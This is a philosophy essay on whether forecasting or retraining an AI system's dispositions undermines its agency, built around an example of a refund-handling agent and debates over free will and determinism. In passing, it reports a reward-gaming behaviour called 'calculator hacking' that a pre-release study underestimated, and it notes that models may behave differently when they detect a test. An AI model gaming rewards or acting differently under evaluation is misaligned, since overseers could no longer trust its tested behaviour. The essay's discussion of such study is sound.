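# Whether Predicting or Controlling a System's Dispositions Undermines Its Agency

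## What it means to predict, control and be an agent

Agency is the capacity to act, which means pursuing goals on the basis of some representation of the world. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether a person is free if earlier events settle what she will do, or if someone else can predict it. A similar question now arises for AI systems. The companies that build them try to predict how a system will behave, and if they dislike the predicted behavior, they change the system until it behaves differently. If they can do both well, one might conclude that the system never acts and that only its maker does.

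An online shop might let an AI agent handle refund requests. The agent consists of a language model, which is a program that has learned to write replies from a very large body of text, and software that lets the model look up orders and send payments. A customer asks for her money back two days after the thirty-day limit and attaches a letter from a hospital. The company that made the model has tested it on many similar requests and predicts that it will pay. The company could retrain the model to refuse but leaves it alone, and the agent pays. Was the payment the agent's action or the model maker's?

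Makers can already do part of this forecasting. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies fell into any of 20 categories of misbehaviour and compared these rates with the model's behaviour in public use. For GPT-5.4, the most recent model, they fixed the predictions before looking at the results. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the method badly underestimated "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, predicting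 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual figure was 35.2.

These are all rates, and a rate doesn't tell us what will happen in a single case. An insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn next year without knowing which. Work on single decisions is closer to the refund example. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers one belief from a model's answers to questions about probabilities, then uses it to predict the model's decisions. The predictions were much worse for less capable models, so by this measure more capable models are more predictable.

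### Agency and its stronger relatives

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the usual philosophical account counts a being as an agent if it can act intentionally, and the standard theory adds that beliefs, desires and intentions must cause the being's movement in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is needed because a desire can cause a movement that isn't an action. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and is so unnerved by the thought that his hand opens.

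Things much simpler than climbers may also be agents of a kind. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a profile of seven capacities that each come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and independence from outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to settle on a reef ranks low on this profile. So does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. Both still differ from a grain of sand in a current, even if the grain follows the same path. The refund agent, which reads a letter, compares it with a policy and picks a response, ranks well above the vacuum cleaner. However, people set its end goal, as Chai and Railton note they mostly do for today's AI agents.

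Some philosophers would not call today's machines agents. Realists about mental states want evidence that a system has internal states with representational content. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency reports, require metabolic self-maintenance even for minimal agency, a condition that bacteria meet but no present machine does. These objections concern what goes on inside the system and would apply equally to a machine that nobody could predict or retrain, so we can set them aside here.

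The maker forecasts, and could alter, a disposition, which is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. A thing can have a disposition that never shows. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* sets out the traditional analysis before amending it. On that analysis, an object is fragile if and only if it would break when struck, so a glass that would break when struck is fragile even if it sits unbroken in a cupboard for years. Likewise, the refund agent is disposed to pay late claimants with hospital letters even on days when none of them writes.

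"Autonomy" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) explain in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that in robotics, an autonomous machine is one that perceives its surroundings, learns, and works without an operator. In philosophy, autonomy is self-government, or acting from values that are in the relevant sense one's own. Their example is a soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary, then grows uneasy, thinks the matter through, and becomes a peace activist. The refund agent is autonomous in the engineering sense, but it is much less clear whether it could be autonomous in the philosophical sense.

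Free will is the control over one's choices that most philosophers think is required for moral responsibility, which makes someone a fit target for praise or blame. The debate is over which sort of control this is (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) proposes a fairly undemanding answer. He holds that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has different courses of action open to it, and controls what it does, in the sense that its intentions make the difference to its actions. This means that it would not perform an action without the intention to do so, and that with the intention it would also perform the action in similar circumstances.

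Even so, List counts free will as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack that capacity. A vacuum cleaner is a simpler system that pursues its goal even when it swallows an earring, and nobody blames it. Agency without responsibility is therefore common, so proving that the refund agent deserves no blame would not show that it does not act.

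### Determined, predicted, controllable, controlled

The worry about the refund agent mixes up four different conditions. Earlier states of the world may determine what a system does, someone may predict what it does, someone may be able to control it, and someone may actually be controlling it.

Determinism is the thesis that the complete past and the laws of nature fix a single future. Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated it in the early nineteenth century by imagining an intelligence that knows every force and position in the universe and so foresees everything, and people have confused determinism with predictability ever since. *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that neither implies the other. If one rod hangs from the end of another and the pair swings, the equations of motion fix its path exactly, but an error in the starting angle too small to measure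 soon ruins any forecast. Conversely, a casino can predict its yearly takings very well even if each spin of the wheel is pure chance.

Being able to predict a system does not mean being able to control it, either. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends know in advance that he will order something else at a restaurant, but they cannot make him order wine. Astronomers, likewise, can predict an eclipse but cannot control it.

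Someone may also hold that power and leave it unused. A driving instructor with a second set of pedals can stop the car at any moment, and if the pupil drives well the instructor's foot never moves. The pupil has driven the car. (Harry Frankfurt's famous thought experiments rest on a hidden controller of this sort, who would force the action but never needs to.)

Actual control requires more than a causal contribution. Dennett (2019) writes in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* that "causation and control are not the same thing," and illustrates the difference with remote control and ballistic trajectories. The pilot of a radio-controlled plane watches it and corrects its course. A gunner causes a shell's whole flight but can't control it after it leaves the barrel. A controller doesn't need to foresee everything, since a rider can control a horse even when its next swerve surprises her.

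In the refund case, the maker has made a prediction and has the power to intervene. It is harder to say whether the maker controlled the payment. Nobody touched the model that day, but the maker had trained it months before. That seems like a clear exercise of control, though perhaps more like the gunner's than the pilot's.

### Two divisions among theories of free will

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny it. Albert Einstein expressed the incompatibilist view in 1929, when he told a reporter that he could claim no credit for his work because forces beyond our control determine everything. Jeffries opens his review of *Just Deserts*, a debate between Daniel Dennett and Gregg Caruso, with this remark. List cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% called themselves compatibilists.

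Timpe (2018), in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, distinguishes two kinds of account of freedom, a division that cuts across the previous one. On leeway accounts, freedom requires that the agent had other courses of action open to her. On sourcehood accounts, it requires that the action originate in her in the right way, whether or not she had alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) presents an argument from each idea against freedom in a deterministic world. The first is that if the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, no one can do otherwise. The second is that if conditions sufficient for an action existed before the agent was born, she is not its ultimate source. Some compatibilists answer the first argument by claiming that people can do otherwise even if determinism is true, and others by denying that freedom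 requires this ability. In answer to the second, compatibilists seldom claim that determined people are ultimate sources, and usually argue that being a source in a more modest sense is enough.

### How a learned system gets its dispositions

No programmer wrote a rule about hospital letters into the refund agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that models of this kind learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between units is called its weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run this process over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. This gives the model general knowledge but doesn't train it for a particular job.

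Fine-tuning then trains the same network further on a smaller set of examples, chosen for the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, another common method, developers reward some outputs and penalise others, often based on human ratings. If the raters preferred lenient replies to sick customers, training shifted the weights to make such replies more likely, and the agent's disposition toward the woman with the hospital letter may come from that. It could also come from pre-training text that nobody at the company read.

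The report also describes firms that build a customer-service chatbot on top of another company's system. The shop in the example would typically put written instructions, such as "be generous in cases of illness", before every conversation. These change what the agent does without changing its weights, so the shop can shape the agent's conduct by editing the instructions, while the maker can do so by retraining it.

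Finally there is the choice between deterministic and random output. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and for each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose, to simplify, that the refund depended on one word, with a score of 2 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse". The agent would pay in 88% of runs at T = 1, 73% at T = 2, and 98% at T = 0.5. As T falls toward zero, "pay" becomes certain. Operators who want repeatable output have the software take the highest-scoring token every time.

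The random draw usually comes from a deterministic routine that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. With the weights, the input, the seed and the same machinery, an engineer could in principle reproduce the run exactly. Without the seed, she can give only the probability of each outcome. This is one reason *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) includes the consistency of a model's answers across reruns of a single input among the things worth forecasting. A correct forecast may well be "it will pay about nine times in ten". Raising the temperature makes the agent harder to predict but doesn't give it more control over the outcome.

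### The argument against agency

With these distinctions in hand, the suspicion that the refund agent does not really act can take the form of an argument.

1. The maker can reliably predict what the agent will do.
2. If someone can reliably predict what a system will do, no other course is open to it. (The step from prediction.)
3. A system with no other course open to it is not an agent. (The step from missing alternatives.)
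4. The maker can change the agent's dispositions at will.
5. If someone can change a system's dispositions at will, that person, and not the system, is the source of what it does. (The step from another's control.)
6. A system that is not the source of what it does is not an agent.
7. Therefore the refund agent is not an agent.

Premises 1 to 3 and premises 4 to 6 form two independent arguments for the same conclusion. Anyone who wants to defend the system's agency has to refute both.

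The step from prediction has had some support. List rejects it, but mentions Krausová and Hazan (2013) and Sanchis (2018) as authors who relate free will to unpredictability. Dennett, by contrast, made successful prediction in terms of beliefs and desires the criterion for being an agent. The casino example counts against premise 2, because the casino's takings are predictable even though, if the wheel is truly random, they could have been different.

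Rejecting premise 2 would not protect what premise 3 targets, however. A critic can drop prediction and argue that the weights, the input and the seed leave only one possible output, whether or not anybody works it out beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism makes the same point about people. It describes a demon who foresees a whole human life and watches it as one watches a marionette, but does not control it. On that account, physical necessity is what frightens us, and it would exist without the demon.

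Premise 5 wrongly treats having the power to control a system as using that power. The driving instructor could take over the car, but that doesn't mean she is driving it. A more careful critic would appeal to the training the maker has already carried out, and would find support in the manipulation arguments, which start from people whose values someone else has secretly implanted.

This conclusion is also stronger than the ones philosophers have usually defended. The two classical arguments conclude that no one acts of her own free will, which is weaker than the claim that no one acts. Premises 3 and 6 become much harder to dismiss if "an agent" is replaced with "free" or "responsible". Hakli and Mäkelä defend a similarly limited claim about robots. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build in every capacity that moral agency requires, including critical reflection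 on values. They maintain that the robot's history as a product of engineering would still undermine its autonomy and therefore its responsibility. Their argument does not require denying that the robot acts.

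## Does being predictable take agency away?

One step in the argument against the refund agent was that if someone can reliably predict what a system will do, the system can't do anything else. The casino example shows that ordinary reliability doesn't support this. A defender of the step could appeal instead to a forecaster who cannot be wrong. Suppose the maker has such a forecaster, who predicts that the agent will pay. The agent then seems unable to refuse, because a refusal would make an infallible forecast false.

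The inference mixes up two claims that sound almost the same in English. Let F stand for "an infallible forecaster has predicted the payment" and P for "the agent pays", and read □ as "necessarily":

□(F → P)

F → □P

The upper formula is true, because it only spells out what "infallible" means. The lower one means that once the forecast exists, the payment could not have failed to happen, and this does not follow. Similarly, a widow must have been married at some point, but it does not follow that she had to marry. Boethius drew this distinction in the *Consolation of Philosophy*, in about 524. If you know that a man is walking, he must be walking, but your knowledge does not make him walk. He could have sat down, and then you would not have known that he was walking. In the same way, if the agent had been going to refuse, an infallible forecaster would have predicted a refusal.

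A better version of the argument relies on the past being fixed. The maker issued the forecast last week, and nobody can change that now. If the forecast guarantees the payment, then it seems nobody can change the payment either. Nelson Pike gave the best-known modern version of this argument in 1965, about God's foreknowledge. William of Ockham had already replied in the fourteenth century that some facts about the past depend on what happens later.

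Ockham's answer is harder to accept for a printed sheet of paper than for a divine belief, because the printing is as fixed as any other past event. But a sheet based on a guess doesn't guarantee the payment. If the forecaster instead calculated the payment from the state of the model and the workings of the machine, then that earlier state rules out a refusal, with or without the sheet. This is the argument from determinism again, which doesn't require a forecaster.

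Leibniz believed that God foresees every human act, but he still wanted to preserve human freedom. He held that reasons "incline without necessitating". In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he wrote that Caesar was certain to cross the Rubicon but that it was not necessary, because there is no contradiction in the idea of Caesar stopping at the bank. Leibniz also thought that people always act on their strongest inclination, so his view establishes only that acting otherwise is logically possible. Non-necessitation requires more, namely that earlier states of the world do not make the action the only possible one.

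The phrase fits better where reasons only make an act likely, as with an agent that pays nine out of ten late claimants. It also fits some of the brain research that people cite against free will. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* points out that a prediction from brain activity with 60 percent accuracy may pick up only a leaning toward one option, not a decision the brain has already made.

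### Forecasting someone by her reasons

Dennett came close to reversing the inference from being predictable to lacking agency. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as rational. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

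Someone could predict the refund by knowing that the agent aims to apply the shop's policy fairly and has read that the customer was in hospital when the deadline passed. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system, the kind of thing that has beliefs and acts on them. On this view, predictability from aims and beliefs is a mark of agency. If a woman's friends knew all her aims and beliefs but still could not predict even roughly what she would do next, they would be more likely to suspect an illness than to think her unusually free.

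List thinks this definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He also requires more than successful prediction. We can predict a thermostat by crediting it with a belief about the temperature and a desire to change it, but a mechanical description works at least as well, so we have no reason to say that the thermostat chooses. List does agree that being predictable doesn't take agency away from people. They are often predictable because they choose for reasons that others understand, as List's friends understand why he never orders wine.

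This reply covers forecasts based on reasons, but a critic may be more disturbed by a forecaster who ignores reasons and calculates from the mechanism. Dennett also had a story about this case, in which a Martian who can compute the path of every particle watches a woman take a telephone call from her husband. The husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. A human bystander predicts that a car will soon pull up and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same forecast after a gigantic calculation, and the bystander's success looks like magic to him. His forecast is correct, but he has missed a real pattern. His calculation doesn't show that the husband's plans had no effect, because he computed the physical details of those plans along with everything else.

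Whether a forecast from a system's mechanism threatens its agency depends on whether that mechanism responds to reasons. We can test this by changing the reasons and seeing whether the forecast changes. If the customer had attached a restaurant bill instead of the hospital letter, an engineer calculating from the weights might well have predicted a refusal. In that case, her calculation describes the agent's response to the letter in terms of weights.

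In another of Dennett's examples, the digger wasp, predicting behaviour from mechanism does lower our estimate of agency. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If an experimenter has moved the cricket a few centimetres, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. In philosophers' telling she will do this forty times, though real wasps seem to vary more. The prediction lowers our estimate because it reveals that her behaviour stays the same when the reason for it has gone, and we would have learned as much by watching her without predicting anything.

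Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, suspect that people confuse the two kinds of case. They propose that people hesitate to hold someone responsible when they think her reasons played no part in causing her behaviour. They cite an experiment by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran (2007) in which every participant read about agents whose actions followed deterministically from earlier events. Some texts described the immediate causes as thoughts, desires and plans, and others described them as chemical reactions and neural processes. Participants ascribed free will and responsibility significantly more often after reading the psychological version. Since both versions were deterministic, readers of the neural version probably inferred that the agents' reasons played no part in their actions.

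### Forecasts that the agent hears

So far, the agent has not heard the forecast. If the agent hears it, the forecast can affect what the agent does. For example, a box might have a lamp and two buttons, marked "on" and "off". An observer presses a button to announce whether the lamp will be lit a minute later, and the box is wired to do the opposite. She cannot announce a correct forecast, even though the box is deterministic and its circuit is simple. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

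If 1 means "on", 0 means "off", and r(x) is what the lamp does after the announcement x, then the technician has built r(x) = 1 − x. A correct announcement would need x = 1 − x, so x would have to be one half, and there is no button for that. The observer can still predict the lamp. Once she has pressed a button, she knows what the lamp will do and can tell a friend, but no prediction she announces to the box will be correct.

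In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, asked whether public forecasts of elections and markets must defeat themselves in this way. They need not. Suppose that a pollster publishes the share p of the vote that a candidate will get, and that some of the candidate's supporters stay at home if her lead looks safe. Let the share she actually gets be

r(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

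If the pollster publishes 80%, the candidate gets only 40%. A correct forecast has to satisfy p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p of about 0.533, so if she publishes 53.3%, the candidate gets 53.3%. She could also find this number by trial and error, using each result as the next forecast: 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on. Each error is half the size of the one before.

A self-confirming forecast exists whenever r is continuous and stays between 0 and 1. The difference r(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. (Simon used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.) Without continuity, allowing probabilities as forecasts does not guarantee a self-confirming one. For example, if the technician rewires the box to light the lamp whenever the announced chance is one half or less, and to leave it dark otherwise, no announced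 probability is correct.

The contrary box has nothing that anyone would want to call freedom. The shop could make its refund agent contrary with a one-line instruction to do the opposite of any forecast it reads. Nobody could then correctly tell the agent what it would decide, but it would, if anything, be less of an agent than before, because the hospital letter would no longer affect its decision once it had read a forecast. A woman who visits her sick mother after hearing that her friends expect her to is no less free because they were right.

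Prediction also has general limits that don't depend on contrariness. Seth Lloyd argued in 2012, from results about what computers can work out, that a decision maker cannot in general know what it will decide without going through the deciding. David Wolpert proved in 2008 that any device within a universe faces limits on what it can infer about that universe, whatever the laws of nature are. Clech (2026) notes in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* that Lloyd offered his result as an explanation of the impression of free will. That claim is suitably modest, because limits of this kind also apply to plenty of machines that nobody regards as free, and they tell us more about the forecaster's position than about the system being forecast. Like the pair of swinging rods, a system can defy forecasting and still be determined, as Clech also points out.

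Krumm and Mueller (2023), whose work Clech also summarises, use these ideas more subtly. Roughly, they count a process as the source of its behaviour if nobody can reproduce that behaviour without representing the structure of the process. A process can meet this criterion and still be exactly predictable. An engineer who forecasts a language model's output exactly, by running the model beforehand with the same seed, has run the agent's own processing early, so it would be odd for her to conclude that this processing contributes nothing.

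### Clech's case against the exact forecast

If someone correctly predicted an agent's answer to a letter before the agent began to read it, the reading can still seem like a formality. Clech, a researcher at a strategic studies centre of the French Air and Space Force, has turned this feeling into an argument with explicit premises. It is the most careful case for the view that exact prediction takes something away from the agent.

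Clech considers a system that includes the agent and every observer or device with an informational connection to the decision beforehand. If any part of this system already holds an exact and usable record of what the agent will do, he argues, the act only carries out a distinction that the system already contained. It is no longer the event that first singles out one future among several. Clech calls this role "singularising priority" and regards it as essential to free choice in the full sense. He does not claim that the forecast causes the act, and he allows that a true forecast with no connection to the system would not undermine free choice.

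His central theorem is that three claims about a decision cannot all be true:

- The act is what first singles out the outcome.
- Adding a device that only reads, and influences nothing, leaves the standing of the act unchanged.
- Someone could add such a device, and it would give the exact outcome beforehand.

In the proof, Clech adds the device to the system. Its output is then present before the act, so the act cannot be what first singles out the outcome. But the device influenced nothing, so adding it should not have changed the act's standing. With further assumptions, Clech derives that no fast algorithm could predict such acts and even, conditionally, that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved quickly. He does not claim to have shown that human beings satisfy these assumptions.

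The theorem is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject one of its assumptions. The weakest is where Clech draws the system's boundary. He treats forecaster and agent as one system because information passes between them, but in his set-up it passes only one way. A seismograph takes readings from a volcano without becoming part of it. Clech's boundary also implies that the payment lacks the standing of a full choice if the maker keeps the forecast on a server connected to the decision. Moving the file to a sealed vault removes this obstacle, even though the agent reads the same letter and processes it identically in both cases. Clech acknowledges that keeping the act's special role means letting its status depend on a device that changes nothing.

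Giving up the special role is more natural. "Settling what happens" can mean making it happen or making it known, and Clech's argument is appealing largely because of the second meaning. Suppose that one of List's friends writes "sparkling water" on a napkin before List sits down. The waiter still brings the water if the friend tears up the napkin, but brings nothing if List leaves without ordering. What arrives therefore depends on List's order and not on the napkin, even though the napkin came first.

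Clech would reply that the difference between water and wine was present before the order. That may be so, but the friend got it from her knowledge of what List likes. And if she could be exactly right every time because List's earlier state fixes his order, then the order already fails Clech's separate condition that nothing before an act determines it. The ban on forecasts rules out additional cases only where an exact forecast exists and no earlier cause fixes the outcome. An engineer with a copy of the weights doesn't have that kind of forecast, though God might.

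Even if Clech's whole argument is accepted, little of it bears on agency in the sense of acting for goals. He says the argument is compatible with high-probability prediction, such as a forecast that the agent will pay nine times in ten. He also grants that a determined system which understands reasons and anticipates consequences can be a proper target of praise and blame, though on his account it lacks the standing of an ultimate source.

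### What people make of a perfectly predicted voter

*It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) reports three experiments in which most participants ascribed free will and responsibility to a person whose decisions could be perfectly predicted, unless the story raised the prospect of manipulation. The experiments tested whether common sense supports the view that prediction destroys free will, as philosophers who hold that view often claim. Sam Harris, for one, asked his readers to imagine a perfect brain scanner and expected them to see that free will is an illusion. In Experiment 1, participants read about future brain imaging that predicts every decision, and in one of the two scenarios the scientists could also manipulate people. Experiment 2 put more stress on the idea that the mind is physical. Experiment 3 replaced the scanners with mindreaders and suggested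 that mind and body are separate.

Nahmias and Thompson give the full text of such a story, with figures from 122 students at Georgia State University. A woman called Jill wears a brain-scanning cap for a month. Scientists can read her brain activity but cannot alter it, and they predict everything she does with 100% accuracy before she is aware of deciding. She votes for Smith for President and Green for Governor, as they predicted. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, and they predict that too.

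Of these students, 91% agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90.2% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12.3% thought that people would lack free will if the technology existed. Most students (80%) considered the technology possible, so they weren't dismissing the story as fantasy. Most (85.2%) also called Jill the cause of her vote, and only 21.4% agreed that her reasons had no effect on what she did. The answers about reasons and freedom were closely correlated (r = 0.59), as one would expect from Nahmias and Thompson's account of mechanism and reasons.

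In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017) suspected that the participants had not accepted the perfect prediction. They gave the 2014 story, word for word, to a new group and added questions about what else Jill could have done. Again 94% said that she chose freely. But of those who said so, 69% also said that she could have voted for someone else after the brain activity that predicted her vote had occurred, and 84% said that she could still have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice. According to Rose and colleagues, these people had imagined an undetermined choice in a story that ruled one out, so their answers are not evidence about free will under perfect prediction.

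This is a serious challenge, though the results are mixed. "Could have voted for someone else" is ambiguous, because a participant may have meant only that Jill would have voted differently if she had wanted to, which is consistent with the story. Rose and colleagues addressed this in a later experiment about pressing a button with the left or right hand. Participants rated the statement that someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still decide to use the other hand. The average was 5.23 on a seven-point scale, on the side of agreement, and it is hard to read this statement as meaning only that Jill would have acted differently if she had wanted to.

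An earlier version of the button experiment gives some support to the other side. In that version, 97% of participants said that Jill chose freely, but only 24% of them thought she could have used the other hand after the brain activity had occurred. So most called the choice free without making that particular mistake, although 62% said she could have changed her mind when she became aware of her choice.

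Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, extended the challenge to an older story in which a supercomputer predicts, twenty years before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. In the original 2005 study, 76% of participants said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. Nadelhoffer and colleagues gave this story and a related one to 1,296 people, with a robot replacing the human in half of the versions. They asked, for instance, whether there was at least a slight chance that Jeremy would not do what the computer had predicted. Many of the people who called the agents free and responsible had read such chances into the story, and the researchers conclude that answers to these scenarios are not reliable evidence that common sense is compatibilist. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* goes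 further, reporting that most people's judgments are incompatibilist once researchers point out the different senses of "could have done otherwise".

The dispute is therefore about determinism and what people tacitly assume when they read a story. The studies of Jill count against Harris's expectation, because in none of them did prediction by itself lead most people to deny her freedom. The dispute also concerns free will and responsibility, which require more than agency, so someone could agree entirely with Rose and colleagues and still think that Jill voted.

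### How predictable learned systems are now

No one can forecast a current AI system the way the scientists forecast Jill. The system's consistency limits how accurate a forecaster without the seed can be. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured that consistency on very simple tasks, such as counting how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models each answered 544 questions six times. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. From the answers, the researchers computed how often a single answer is right and how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers.

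| Model | Single answer right | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. They are probably more reliable than this in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had failed.

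If the errors of GPT-6.2 Astra fell at random, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 70% of the time, since 0.978 to the sixteenth power is 0.70. The actual figure is much higher because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeated failures are easy to forecast once someone has seen them but hard to forecast beforehand, because failing one question only weakly predicts failing a nearly identical one. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models did poorly on the same variant, while the other three variants caused little trouble, although the researchers had checked that all four posed the same task.

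A forecaster who takes the intentional stance cannot foresee such failures, because she assumes that the model reads the question and answers it, and the awkward variant gives a sensible reader no reason to answer differently. She will also be wrong when a model recites the textbook solution to a riddle after someone has changed its key condition, another error that Kelly and colleagues found. Here the models are a little like the wasp, continuing a routine after the reason for it has gone. People do this too, and in the same study individual human raters answered 90.8% of the basic questions correctly.

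The maker of the refund agent may therefore predict very well how the agent handles hospital letters in general and still be wrong about one with an unusual layout. Forecasts based on tests can also be wrong because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test than it does with real customers.

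## Could a determined system have done otherwise?

Many philosophers think freedom requires non-necessitation, meaning that earlier states of the world leave more than one action possible. The refund agent's payment fails this condition once the seed is fixed, and every human action fails it if determinism is true.

The best-known argument that determinism rules out free will is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. *A master argument for incompatibilism?* gives an informal version. If determinism is true, everything that happens is a consequence of past events and the laws of nature, and we control neither. We don't control the consequences of things we don't control. So if determinism is true, we control nothing, including our own actions.

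### The consequence argument step by step

Van Inwagen's formal version, which *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) sets out, uses a special symbol, N. "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Two rules govern it:

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np. No one has a choice about a logically necessary truth.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. If no one has a choice about whether the storm comes, or about whether the storm will sink the ferry if it comes, then no one has a choice about whether the ferry sinks.

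Let H describe the complete state of the world before there were any human beings, let L state the laws of nature, and let A say that Brutus stabs Caesar. The argument then runs:

1. □((H & L) → A), which is what determinism implies.
2. □(H → (L → A)), which rearranges step 1.
3. N(H → (L → A)), from 2 by Alpha.
4. NH, because no one has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → A), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
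6. NL, because no one has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NA, from 5 and 6 by Beta.

So Brutus never had a choice about stabbing Caesar. Any other action could take the place of A.

Beta is invalid as originally stated. Thomas McKay and David Johnson noticed in 1996 that Alpha and Beta together imply that if no one has a choice about p, and no one has a choice about q, then no one has a choice about "p and q". But suppose that a woman leaves a coin in her pocket all day. She has no choice about whether it fails to land heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same goes for tails. Yet she does have a choice about whether it lands neither way, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the definition of N, so that Np now means roughly that p would be true whatever anyone did, among the things they are able to do. The coin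 is no longer a counterexample under this definition, because it might have landed heads if she had tossed it.

A version for machines does not require the universe to be deterministic. We can replace H with the weights, the letter and the seed, and L with the workings of the software and hardware. The agent had no choice about any of these, so apparently it had no choice about paying.

### What "could have" might mean

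In 1912 G. E. Moore suggested that "he could have done otherwise" may mean only that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to. Brutus would have kept his dagger in his belt if he had chosen to, and determinism doesn't make this false. On Moore's reading, then, the consequence argument has a false conclusion, so it must contain a mistake.

This conditional analysis has trouble with people who can't make the relevant choice. Suppose a man is so terrified of lifts that he cannot choose to enter one. His legs work, so he would walk in if he chose to. The analysis therefore implies that he can enter the lift, which seems wrong. We could add that he must also be able to choose to enter, but then we would need to explain what "able" means in that condition.

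*Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) backs this up with a logical test adapted from Keith Lehrer. Suppose that the man doesn't try to enter the lift, and that he can't enter it if he doesn't try. It follows that he can't enter it, but not that he would fail if he tried. So "he can" and "he would succeed if he tried" don't mean the same thing.

The conditional analysis is also too weak a test of whether the refund agent could have declined a claim. The shop's software has a working command for declining a claim, so if the agent chose to decline, the refusal would go through. This would still be true if training had made the agent so lenient that no letter, however dishonest, could get it to refuse.

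David Lewis replied to van Inwagen in 1981 by questioning whether the laws are fixed in the sense the argument needs. Suppose that determinism is true and that a woman leaves her hand resting on a desk. Lewis held that she was able to raise it, and that if she had, some small event just beforehand, perhaps in her brain, would have violated the actual laws. Philosophers call such an event a local miracle. But Lewis denied that she could do anything that would itself break a law, such as throwing a stone faster than light.

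Other compatibilists deny that the past must be held fixed. They say that if she had raised her hand, the past would have been different, though she has no power to change it. *No Easy Compatibilism* argues that both replies are hard to accept, because we normally think that the actual past and laws limit what we can do now. Sekatskaya (2024) explains in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities* that the two sides disagree about which possible situations are relevant. Incompatibilists consider only situations with the same past and laws, while classical compatibilists also consider some that differ slightly, for instance in the agent's psychological states.

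For the refund agent, the second kind of reply sounds ordinary. If the agent had refused, the seed or the letter would have been different, and nobody would call that a miracle. But a critic will point out that the agent had no power over either.

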